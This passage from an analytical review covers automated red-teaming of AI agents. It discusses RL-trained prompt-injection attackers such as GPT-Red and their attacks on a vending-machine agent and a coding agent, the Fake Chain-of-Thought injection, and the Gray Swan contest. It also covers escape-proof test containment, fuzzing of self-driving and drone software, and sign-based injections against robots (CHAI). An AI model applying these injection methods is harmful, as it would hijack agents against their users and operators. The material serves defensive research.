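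advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

It then makes injections with a positive advantage more likely. If two out of eight work, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight work or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. An attacker therefore needs opponents it beats sometimes but not always. Self-play can supply them because both sides improve together. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Red uses this calculation.

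### Results against agents and newer models

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it on targets and scenarios not used in training.

One target was Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation, where it could send attacks and see which tools the agent used. GPT-Red then tried the resulting attack on the real agent and met all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

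These attacks succeeded at the system level against an agent in actual use, so they are better evidence than a benchmark score. They were transfer attacks, with the simulation as the surrogate. The simulation closely mirrored the target, so it was a far better surrogate than the sign researchers had for their production cars. An attacker without such a copy would have to build one or practise on the real machine and risk being noticed. The test also covered only one machine.

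In another test, OpenAI used ten data-theft scenarios against Codex CLI, its programming agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. It compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to attack the same agent. GPT-Red stole data in more of the scenarios and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The comparison helps separate the effect of GPT-Red's special training from the general ability of a strong model.

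OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company says that the model's general capabilities did not suffer and that the gain did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

The 0.05 per cent failure rate covers attacks that arrive directly in the conversation, not those hidden in an email or web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates were higher when attacks came through tools and external content. GPT-5.6 scored above 97 per cent on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. A score of 97 per cent would mean three failures in 100, which is 60 times the direct rate, although the attacks were different. OpenAI also measured the direct rate using the attacker that GPT-5.6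 had trained against. The test scenarios were new, but an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

Tests with fixed attacks no longer reveal much about these models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known injections in connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. The earlier GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 1.000. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate.

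### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. The scenarios came from OpenAI's replica of a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in detail.

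In the original contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point where they could insert text, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. In one scenario, they had to make it mark an email about an urgent deadline as read.

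In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the agent's final answer concealed this from the user. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with these results. Dziemian and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, and the lowest figure for any model was 35.1 per cent, again for Claude Opus 4.5 (13 of 37 scenarios, excluding a trial round). GPT-5.1 would have had the lowest figure if people had broken it in only 13 per cent of scenarios, so OpenAI must have counted something different. It may have used only some of the scenarios, or rerun the human attacks in its replica. Attacks from the original contest often failed when the researchers repeated them, even on the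 same model. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its announcement.

Contestants and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions. The platform hid the models' names from contestants, who could switch to an easier model at any time. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red had trained at length against language models. OpenAI does not say how many attempts GPT-Red made per scenario, and with enough attempts, even a low success rate per attempt can lead to many broken scenarios.

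The concealment rule could also change the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the judge, for a reported rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24 per cent of the harmful actions passed. Without the rule, the rate would roughly double for Gemini and quadruple for Claude. OpenAI does not say whether its replica kept the rule for both sides.

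None of this makes it likely that people would have beaten GPT-Red, since even 35 per cent of scenarios is far below 84 per cent. But the sixfold gap between 84 and 13 per cent comes from comparing a specialised attacker with a crowd whose attention was divided, so it is weak evidence of what a few expert testers could do with the same time and information.

People also seem to have used at least one of GPT-Red's tricks. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a "novel class" of direct injection called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which presents the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. Its success rate reached 95 per cent or more on GPT-5.1 but is below 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy of the same name as the most successful in the human contest, where it appeared in 13,878 submissions. Their contest involved indirect injections, so the two strategies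 may not be identical, but they share the same basic idea.

Human testing remains important to the companies that build these models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest for agents run by Gray Swan, which has also held the indirect-injection contest repeatedly since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October 2026 Gray Swan began a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). The top performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. This shortage is a good argument for automated attackers, regardless of the exact size of GPT-Red's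 lead.

### An attacker that outsiders cannot use

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals cannot use the malicious abilities it trained into the model. The contest data support this concern, because attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A program that can break well-protected models would probably be even more dangerous to companies with less protected ones.

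The general method is public even though OpenAI has withheld GPT-Red. RL-Hammer and PISmith are published, and *AutoPI* (2026) cites another attacker, from *Climbing the Hill*, that trains on increasingly robust targets until it can attack frontier models. A well-funded criminal group could train something similar, but it would lack OpenAI's computing power and the private reasoning that the company made available to its Atlas attacker. Withholding GPT-Red therefore probably slows attackers down.

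Outsiders cannot check most of the results, because OpenAI trained the attacker, built the scenarios, trained GPT-5.6 against the attacks and measured the improvement. When the success rate falls, an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall comes from a stronger model and how much from training against this particular attacker. Customers can attack GPT-5.6 Sol with tools such as garak or PyRIT, but they cannot reproduce the 0.05 per cent figure. The vending-machine test is easier to believe because Andon Labs could confirm or dispute it.

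Gray Swan's contest shows that a company can share much of its red-teaming work without equipping attackers. Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and scoring software but held back most of the attacks. They released 95 that worked on the open model Qwen but failed on every closed model, and offered to run the full set for others on request. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received all the data. NIST, which houses CAISI, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. OpenAI could let a government institute run GPT-Red on models the institute chooses. At the least, it could publish the number of attempts behind each success rate.

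### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Companies collect successful injections partly to train the next model on them, and tend to assume that a larger collection is better. In a November 2026 study, He and colleagues tested this assumption by running RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

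The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate what the model does when there is no attack, and others learned by reinforcement learning with the defender's reward described above. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-8B, another open model. They tested each trained copy against three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked, so lower is better. The last column is for the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

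| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE-Red's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, at 19 tasks against 11, and the others are one or two tasks out of 40. The tasks were also unusually vulnerable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says the researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always improve a defence, but only weak evidence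 that they weaken it.

He and colleagues think the attackers had become repetitive. An attacker that finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning its reward by reusing it. RL-Hammer has an optional bonus for variety, but the bonus measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators found that the attacker could earn the bonus by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

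To measure repetition, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each successful injection, and a program condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a kind of attack that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had been trained on. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, its score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages.

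PIPETTE-Red adds a bonus for new strategies to the attacker's usual reward:

bonus = A × (1 − E),

where A is 1 if the attack works and E is the rating of how well the existing list explains it. A working attack with a rating of 0.2 earns a bonus of 0.8, and one that the list fully explains earns nothing. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The program rebuilds the list at intervals, so a new trick loses its value once the attacker has used it for a while.

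With this bonus, the score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, and PIPETTE-Red's collection produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons. It was also the largest collection, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so the experiment cannot fully separate the benefit of variety from that of size. The researchers did not check the rating model against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the differences.

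GPT-Red may suffer less from this problem. RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE-Red all attacked an unchanging model, whereas GPT-Red's opponents kept learning, so a repeated trick should have stopped earning rewards. OpenAI says that self-play forced GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but its announcement includes no measure of diversity. The 0.05 per cent would be much more impressive if it covered thousands of different strategies than if it covered thousands of versions of a few. *AutoPI* reports the variety of techniques as a separate result, and OpenAI's figures would be easier to interpret if the company did the same.

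### Keeping the tests contained

A successful attack on an agent with real tools causes harm. One of GPT-Red's goals at the vending machine was to cancel another customer's order, and a similar test on the haulage company's live payment system could cost the company £500. This is why AgentDojo uses a simulated bank and OpenAI's attackers practise in simulators.

The simulation also has to contain the agent, because a capable one might break out of a badly built test. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it has tightened the isolation around its internal work on such models. Gray Swan and outside testers try to escape from each of its test environments, and it monitors the agents for signs of escape. Gray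 Swan's contest rules also require a person to direct every agent, and it bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

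## Searching for crashes of self-driving software in a simulator

A crash on a real road can kill someone, so testers of self-driving software look for crashes in simulators. A simulator also lets them follow the consequences of a mistake, which they cannot do by testing the vision model alone.

Suppose the haulage company buys a self-driving van. At 30 km/h, the van travels 8.3 metres a second. If its camera model checks ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in two in a row, the van travels 1.7 metres before the model detects the pedestrian again, and the tracking software may have filled the gap from earlier pictures. If the model misses the pedestrian for three seconds, the van travels 25 metres, but it may still stop in time because another sensor detected the pedestrian. The van can also crash even if the model recognises everything correctly, because its path-planning software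 can make a mistake.

### Testing the whole loop

Self-driving software usually has four layers. Sensing collects data from cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and other instruments. Perception, which often relies on trained models, works out what is nearby and where the vehicle is. Planning chooses a path, and actuation turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

In an open-loop test, researchers feed the software recorded data and compare its answers with the correct ones. The software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated vehicle, so a wrong turn changes what the sensors pick up afterwards. The software may correct a small error within moments, or the error may grow.

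Many researchers run closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator built on the Unreal video-game engine. In each frame, CARLA applies the driving software's latest commands, moves the vehicle and the other road users, and produces new sensor data. The software uses that data to calculate its next commands.

### Bad driving as a guide

Fuzzing is automated testing that generates many inputs and keeps changing the ones that bring the target closer to failure. An ordinary fuzzer alters a file or message, feeds it to a program and measures code coverage, the share of the program's code that has run. It keeps inputs that reach new code. Its oracle, the check that decides whether a test has failed, is simply whether the program crashes.

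Code coverage and program crashes, the usual guide and oracle for fuzzing, do not suit self-driving software. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) measured code coverage for six hours while testing Autoware, a self-driving system that carmakers and universities use. Coverage soon levelled off at about 32 per cent, yet the simulated car went on to reach new parts of the map, collide with things and break speed limits. Much of the remaining code drew graphics or belonged to modules that the car did not use. Watching for program crashes also misses driving failures, since the software can steer a car into a wall and keep running.

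DriveFuzz is a fuzzer that looks for bad driving by self-driving software. It starts from a simple scenario with a map, a starting point, a destination, sunny weather and no traffic. Its developers prepared 40 of these scenarios on city streets, motorways, interchanges, junctions and roundabouts, and first checked that the self-driving software could complete each one.

DriveFuzz then adds vehicles and pedestrians. Some obey the traffic rules, some perform set manoeuvres such as lane changes, some move in a straight line regardless of anyone else, and some stand still. It can also add invisible slippery patches, like black ice, and vary eight weather settings that affect the sensors, including rain, fog and the height of the sun. It does not feed the sensors false signals because, under its threat model, the attacker controls only things outside the car.

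After a run without a failure, DriveFuzz calculates

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/m).

A and B count the frames with hard acceleration and hard braking, which the team defines as at least 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. T counts hard turns. O and U count oversteer and understeer, in which the car turns more or less than the steering should make it. The shortest distance to another road user is m, and c is a weight the tester chooses. A perfect drive scores close to zero, and a lower score means worse driving.

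DriveFuzz uses the driving score only to guide the search, and it uses three separate oracles to detect failures. One detects collisions, another detects speeding, leaving the lane and running red lights, and the third detects a car that stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. A misleading score therefore mostly wastes time, unlike an error by a judge model that both guides the search and decides what counts as a failure. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child gets a low score, but DriveFuzz does not report a failure.

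### One scenario over three rounds

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's van has to turn left at a junction, c is 10 and distances are in metres. Each round adds one thing to the scenario, tries several versions of it and keeps the one with the lowest score.

| Round | Version | Hard-braking frames | Understeer frames | Shortest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: add a car | Far ahead | 0 | 0 | 20 | −0.5 |
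| | Just ahead | 2 | 0 | 5 | −4 (kept) |
| | In the next lane | 1 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| 2: add a slippery patch | Before the junction | 3 | 0 | 4 | −5.5 |
| | In the turn | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | −12 (kept) |
| | After the junction | 2 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| 3: add a pedestrian | Crosses early | 2 | 6 | 2 | −13 |
| | Crosses as the van leaves the turn | – | – | 0 | Collision |

In the second round, the slippery patch in the turn gives −(2 + 6 + 10/2.5) = −12, so DriveFuzz keeps it. In the third round, the van slides wide and hits the pedestrian. The collision oracle ends the run, and DriveFuzz saves the scenario and recorded data so engineers can look for the cause.

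A random search would have had to find the car, the patch and the pedestrian together. But DriveFuzz also discarded the version with the car in the next lane after one round, although it might have led to a different crash later. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck in this way. It can also miss failures that involve smooth driving. For example, a car might gently follow a false lane painted to curve onto the pavement and keep a good score until it left the road.

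### What DriveFuzz found

DriveFuzz found 30 new bugs in Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. The researchers traced each bug to a layer by working through the recorded data.

| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Actuation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All layers | 17 | 13 | 30 |

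A bug in Autoware shows why it helps to test the perception and planning layers together. The perception layer measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planning layer didn't allow for the car's size. The error did no harm on a straight road, but in a turn the corner of the bumper hit a stationary object that partly blocked the junction.

Behavior Agent had a simpler and more dangerous fault. To save computation, its planner checked for obstacles only in the car's own lane, so the car could hit a clearly visible obstacle when it changed lanes or turned at a junction.

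The researchers attributed 22 of the 30 bugs to faulty logic, six to missing features, two to bad settings and none to what a trained model had learned. Engineers can therefore fix most of them as they would any other software bug, which isn't true of an image model's weakness to small alterations. DriveFuzz tests the car as a black box, so it would still have registered a model's error if that error had caused a crash. Its results suggest that a team looking only for adversarial examples would miss many of the ways to make a car crash.

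The driving score helped to provoke failures. In three six-hour runs on Autoware from one starting scenario, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures with the score as a guide and 10 without it. But all 19 came from the same three bugs, so the experiment does not show that the score helps find more distinct bugs.

To check the oracles, the team deliberately caused five kinds of failure in 100 scenarios each. The oracles caught 496 of the 500 failures and missed four because of a known fault in CARLA's lane sensor. These failures were clear-cut, but deciding who is to blame for a collision is harder. In four of the 30 bugs, the car fails to get out of the way when another vehicle hits it from the side or from behind, and a court would often blame the other driver.

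### Written safety rules for drones

DriveFuzz's oracles detect failures that anyone would recognise. A tester can find rules specific to one machine in its documentation, as *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) did for three programs that fly drones, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. These programs steer mainly by conventional control algorithms, but the method would also suit a vehicle with trained models.

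According to ArduPilot's documentation, a drone may release its parachute only if its motors are armed, it is not in either of two acrobatic modes, it is not climbing and it is above a minimum height. PGFuzz turns the rule into five numbers:

- P₁ is 1 if the parachute is out and −1 if it is not.
- P₂ is 1 if the motors are not armed and −1 if they are.
- P₃ is 1 in an acrobatic mode and −1 otherwise.
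- P₄ = (height − previous height) / height.
- P₅ = (minimum height − height) / minimum height.

It combines them into a distance from a violation:

distance = −min(P₁, max(P₂, P₃, P₄, P₅)).

A negative distance means the drone has broken the rule. In the researchers' example, the minimum height is 100 metres. At 104 metres, with the parachute stowed, P₁ is −1 and the distance is 1. PGFuzz then sends a command to release the parachute while the drone climbs to 106 metres. P₁ becomes 1, P₂ and P₃ are −1, P₄ is 2/106 = 0.02 and P₅ is −0.06. The largest value from P₂ to P₅ is 0.02, so the distance is −0.02. ArduPilot should have rejected the command, because releasing the parachute during a climb can make the drone crash.

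PGFuzz uses the same numbers to guide its search. If more throttle raises P₄, PGFuzz stores that setting and uses it again. After finding a violation, it removes one input at a time to find the shortest sequence that still causes the violation.

Two researchers needed about 13 hours to extract 56 such rules and write them in formal logic. In 48 hours of testing, PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. Ninety of the bugs crashed the flight program itself, which broke a rule that the drone must keep sending "heartbeat" messages to the ground. An ordinary fuzzer's oracle would also recognise these crashes, so the total somewhat overstates what the rules contributed.

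The rules mattered more for finding the 31 logic bugs, such as the parachute error. When the team chose inputs at random from the same reduced set, it found 63 bugs, all arithmetic faults that can crash a program. This is stronger evidence for guided search than DriveFuzz's comparison because it shows that guidance led to different kinds of bugs as well as more failures.

An attacker could trigger 120 of the 156 bugs only by changing the drone's configuration, which is much harder than moving an object into a car's path. Rules taken from documentation also cover only the behavior it describes. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues found 30 rules for ArduPilot but only five for Paparazzi, whose documentation did not explain how the software should behave.

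Other projects extend these ideas. *LawBreaker* tests self-driving software against real traffic laws, on the grounds that reaching a destination without a collision is too weak a standard. *IMUFUZZER* fuzzes drones with realistic sensor noise, which DriveFuzz leaves out.

### Newer ways to generate scenarios

When engineers change the software after a fuzzer finds a crash, they want to know whether they removed the cause or only prevented that one crash. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help answer this. Its program first extracts the pattern behind a failure, such as two routes that cross at the wrong moment. The language model suggests variations in the traffic, route and weather, and fixed rules turn its suggestions into scenarios that DriveFuzz can run. The researchers then judge from the runs and a manual review whether the original cause is still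 present.

In the invented van example, such variations might move the pedestrian's starting point or add rain, but the van would still slide into the pedestrian's path. The review matters because a crash in a new scenario can have an unrelated cause.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) also combines a language model with fuzzing, to produce traffic violations. DriveFuzz took an average of 150 seconds per run and spent 94 per cent of that time on simulation. Other work aims to get more out of each simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) predicts misbehaviour to focus the tests, and *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulations of differing fidelity.

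Companies may not be ready to use these tools. *From Research to Practice* (2026) asked practitioners about AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a neural network to choose promising scenarios. The practitioners saw potential in it, but many of their own scenarios were recordings of real drives that they could not freely change. A fuzzer can do little with a recording if it can't change how the other cars move.

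### Patches on driving systems that use language models

Researchers also use simulators to test whether an altered picture affects a vehicle's decisions. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in pictures and respond in words.

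In one CARLA scenario, the car approached a pedestrian at a crossing, and the patch was on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove along a motorway with a concrete barrier to its right and passed a patch on a billboard. The attack was black-box and took about 6,000 queries per patch. It measured how similar in meaning the system's answer was to a dangerous one, such as advice to accelerate because the road was clear.

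The systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without the attack. The longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. The researchers sampled a frame every half-second, so the advice stayed wrong for about three seconds, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel 25 metres. They conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree before the car acts would not stop the attack.

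This is better evidence than a single wrong detection, but it is still only a result about the model's output. Although the researchers describe the experiments as closed-loop, they scored the recommended action and did not report how often the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. They also reported no test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place, so any large, unfamiliar picture beside the road could have caused some of the effect.

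### DERAIL and the random patch

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) included a random pattern, which changes how its results should be read. Its attack, DERAIL, targets planners that score a fixed list of paths and choose the one with the highest score. The four planners tested choose from lists of 20 to 16,384 paths. If "brake" scores 2.1 and "carry on" scores 2.0, a small change in the picture can reverse the choice. DERAIL is a white-box attack that alters the picture to favour paths that go too fast, swerve or brake suddenly.

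The researchers first altered the pixel values of the front camera's picture directly, by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The planners then chose a path that led to a collision in 25.8 to 50.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 1.0 to 11.3 per cent before. An attacker would need access to the camera feed to do this.

They then simulated a patch on the nearest vehicle ahead. On one driving log, a recording of a single drive, the patch had an attack success rate of 100 per cent against all four planners. A patch of random texture also scored 100 per cent against one of them, GTRS-Aug, a result the paper calls spurious. The paper's table also gives the random patch 100 per cent against a second planner, DiffusionDrive, and shows that planner's collision rate rising from 16.7 to 25 per cent with the random patch, although the text says that collision rates did not change.

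These figures are explained by the definition of success, which counted any fall in the planner's driving score. GTRS-Aug's score fell by 0.01 per cent. Every success rate in this test is either 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers probably compared one average score for the whole log, in which case 100 per cent means one success in one comparison. The collision rates are all multiples of a twelfth, which suggests that the log had 12 scenes and that DERAIL's patch added between one and three collisions.

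The researchers repeated the test on half the logs in the test set:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch | Success rate, random patch | Success rate, DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

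The random patch counted as a success on about half the logs, as expected of a meaningless change that is equally likely to raise or lower a score. By success rate, DERAIL barely beat the random patch on GTRS-Aug. The collision rates are more useful, and show a large effect on DiffusionDrive, a clear one on GTRS-Aug, a smaller one on GTRS-Dense and almost none on GTRS-DP. Even these rates overstate the effect, because the researchers trained a separate patch for each log and tested it on the same log.

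DERAIL's tests also used a non-reactive simulator, described in *NAVSIM* (2024). It shows the planner one recorded moment, then carries out the planner's four-second plan without running the planner again. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Bouzidi and colleagues call the evaluation closed-loop in their appendix, but a closed-loop test typically runs the planner ten times a second, which would allow about 40 corrections over the four seconds.

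A "collision" therefore means that the planner made a dangerous four-second plan. A real car might correct the plan in time, especially if it had a final safety check that rejected dangerous paths. The four planners lack such a check, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one. The error could also be more serious than the test suggests, because such a simulation leaves out mistakes that build up over time, as *BLUE* (2026) points out. *NAVSIM* found that its scores matched closed-loop results better than older open-loop measures did, but that comparison did not involve attacks.

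Researchers could settle the question by repeating the test in a reactive simulator with realistic images. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes one such simulator, HUGSIM, which rebuilds real scenes in three dimensions and lets the surrounding vehicles respond to the self-driving car.

### From the simulator to the road

Bugs in the simulator can also cause crashes. Besides the 30 driving bugs, DriveFuzz found three in CARLA. In one case, Autoware kept steering further left to stay on its path, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. Another bug made CARLA's results occasionally inconsistent. The researchers found these bugs only by going through the recorded data, so a team that just counted crashes would have blamed the driving software.

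A simulated crash may also depend on something that could not happen on a real road. DriveFuzz reduces this risk by keeping road users a few metres apart at the start and limiting other vehicles to about 20 mph and pedestrians to 6 mph. Nobody can appear suddenly in front of the car. However, the speed limits also exclude the fast traffic that is common on motorways.

Developers had confirmed eight of the 17 Autoware bugs when the paper appeared, which is the best evidence that the bugs are real. They had not yet confirmed any of the bugs in Behavior Agent. The confirmed bugs involve places, routes and speeds. In one, Autoware loses track of the car's position under a bridge. Kim, Jeon and colleagues list 11 bugs that an attacker could exploit by placing or moving an object near the car, but developers had confirmed none of those.

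There is even less evidence from real vehicles. Kim, Jeon and colleagues planned to reproduce the failures on a real self-driving car in later work. They mention a project by Fremont and others that generated scenarios to run on a real track, but it did not replay DriveFuzz's bugs. Bouzidi and colleagues tested their patches only in simulation. Fernandez and colleagues also left physical tests for later, but write that weaknesses found in simulation "reliably transfer to physical systems". Most published patches failed on four production cars, which is a good reason to doubt this.

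Until somebody runs those tests, engineers can judge a simulated failure by how much it depends on fine detail. Autoware hit the object at the junction only when the object stood within a particular 66-centimetre stretch, so a car in a slightly different simulator, or a real car with a slightly different turning circle, might miss it. Behavior Agent's failure to check other lanes is visible in its code and should cause problems in any simulator.

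## Drones and robot vehicles that obey written signs

Some newer drones and robots use a vision-language model to make some of their decisions. The haulage company might buy a small delivery robot of this kind for its yard. The robot's camera takes a picture, and the software sends it to the model with a system prompt, which is a fixed set of instructions that describes the task and lists the permitted commands. The model outputs "stop" or "continue", and an ordinary controller carries out the command.

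Engineers like this design because a general-purpose model can handle situations that nobody programmed it for, such as a worker closing a lane with a handwritten board. But the model reads a stranger's poster the same way, and the poster might cause it to output "continue" when somebody is in the robot's path. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that the camera can work perfectly during such an attack. The model reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as an order. This is an indirect prompt injection on paper instead of in a web page or email.

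Older tools each test only half of this problem. A pixel-patch tool searches for patterns of colour without accounting for what words mean. A text-only scanner can send the poster's words to the model but cannot test whether the robot could read them from across the yard. In the 2026 study *When Prompts Control Robots*, researchers added the text of imaginary signs directly to a robot's list of observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real robot would misread some signs.

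### A search over words and colours

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of search after noticing that a sign's wording alone was not enough. Two signs telling a car to drive on failed against DriveLM, a research driving system, which detected pedestrians crossing and stopped. When the researchers changed the colours of one sign but kept its text, the attack worked.

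Their attacker can place a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the robot or its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the robot's task and its exact system prompt. CHAI then chooses the words w and the appearance v of a sign so as to

maximise the number of pictures i for which f(p, Iᵢ + sign(w, v)) = tᵢ.

Here f is the target model, p is the system prompt and Iᵢ is one of the pictures the attacker has collected. Iᵢ + sign(w, v) is that picture with the sign pasted in, and tᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. The attack success rate is this number divided by the number of pictures.

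Using many pictures matters because the attacker cannot know exactly where the robot will be when it sees the sign. It also helps the search by making signs easier to compare. One picture shows only whether a sign worked, but across ten pictures, a sign that works in seven is clearly better than one that works in three.

The number of possible phrases is enormous, so CHAI narrows them down before it considers colours:

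1. A language model receives the system prompt, a description of the robot, the attacker's goal and a word limit, and proposes a short phrase.
2. The program pastes the phrase into the pictures in high-contrast colours, queries the target and counts the successes.
3. The language model sees the score and proposes a different phrase. This continues until the list is full; the researchers stopped at ten.
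4. An optimiser searches for the best combination of phrase and colours.

The optimiser uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws random candidates and shifts the odds towards the best ones. Suppose someone testing the delivery robot has four phrases, A to D, each with a 25 per cent chance of being drawn. The program draws 20 signs, tries them and keeps the best five. If three of those use phrase B, one uses A and one uses D, then in the simplest version the next round draws B 60 per cent of the time, A and D 20 per cent each, and C never. The odds for each colour shift in the same way.

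CHAI could also vary a sign's font, size and position, but the team searched only over text and colours to save queries. They ran the search with Scenic, a language for describing scenes, and VerifAI, a program for testing AI-based systems. They have released their code.

### Results on two drone tasks and a driving system

The team tested CHAI on three tasks, with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open model InternVL2.5 8B making the decisions. In the landing task, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. In the tracking task, CloudTrack, a system that finds and follows an object from a description, searches for a missing police car, and the attacker puts lettering on a civilian car. In the driving task, DriveLM chooses an action after answering questions about six camera views.

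The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier attack by Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024). It uses GPT-4o to study a picture, choose a misleading phrase of one to three words and select a plausible surface for it. An image generator then adds the text so that it looks natural. SceneTAP makes a new attack for every picture, so Burbano and colleagues could not test it on unseen pictures.

| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI, pictures used in the search | CHAI, new pictures |
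|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
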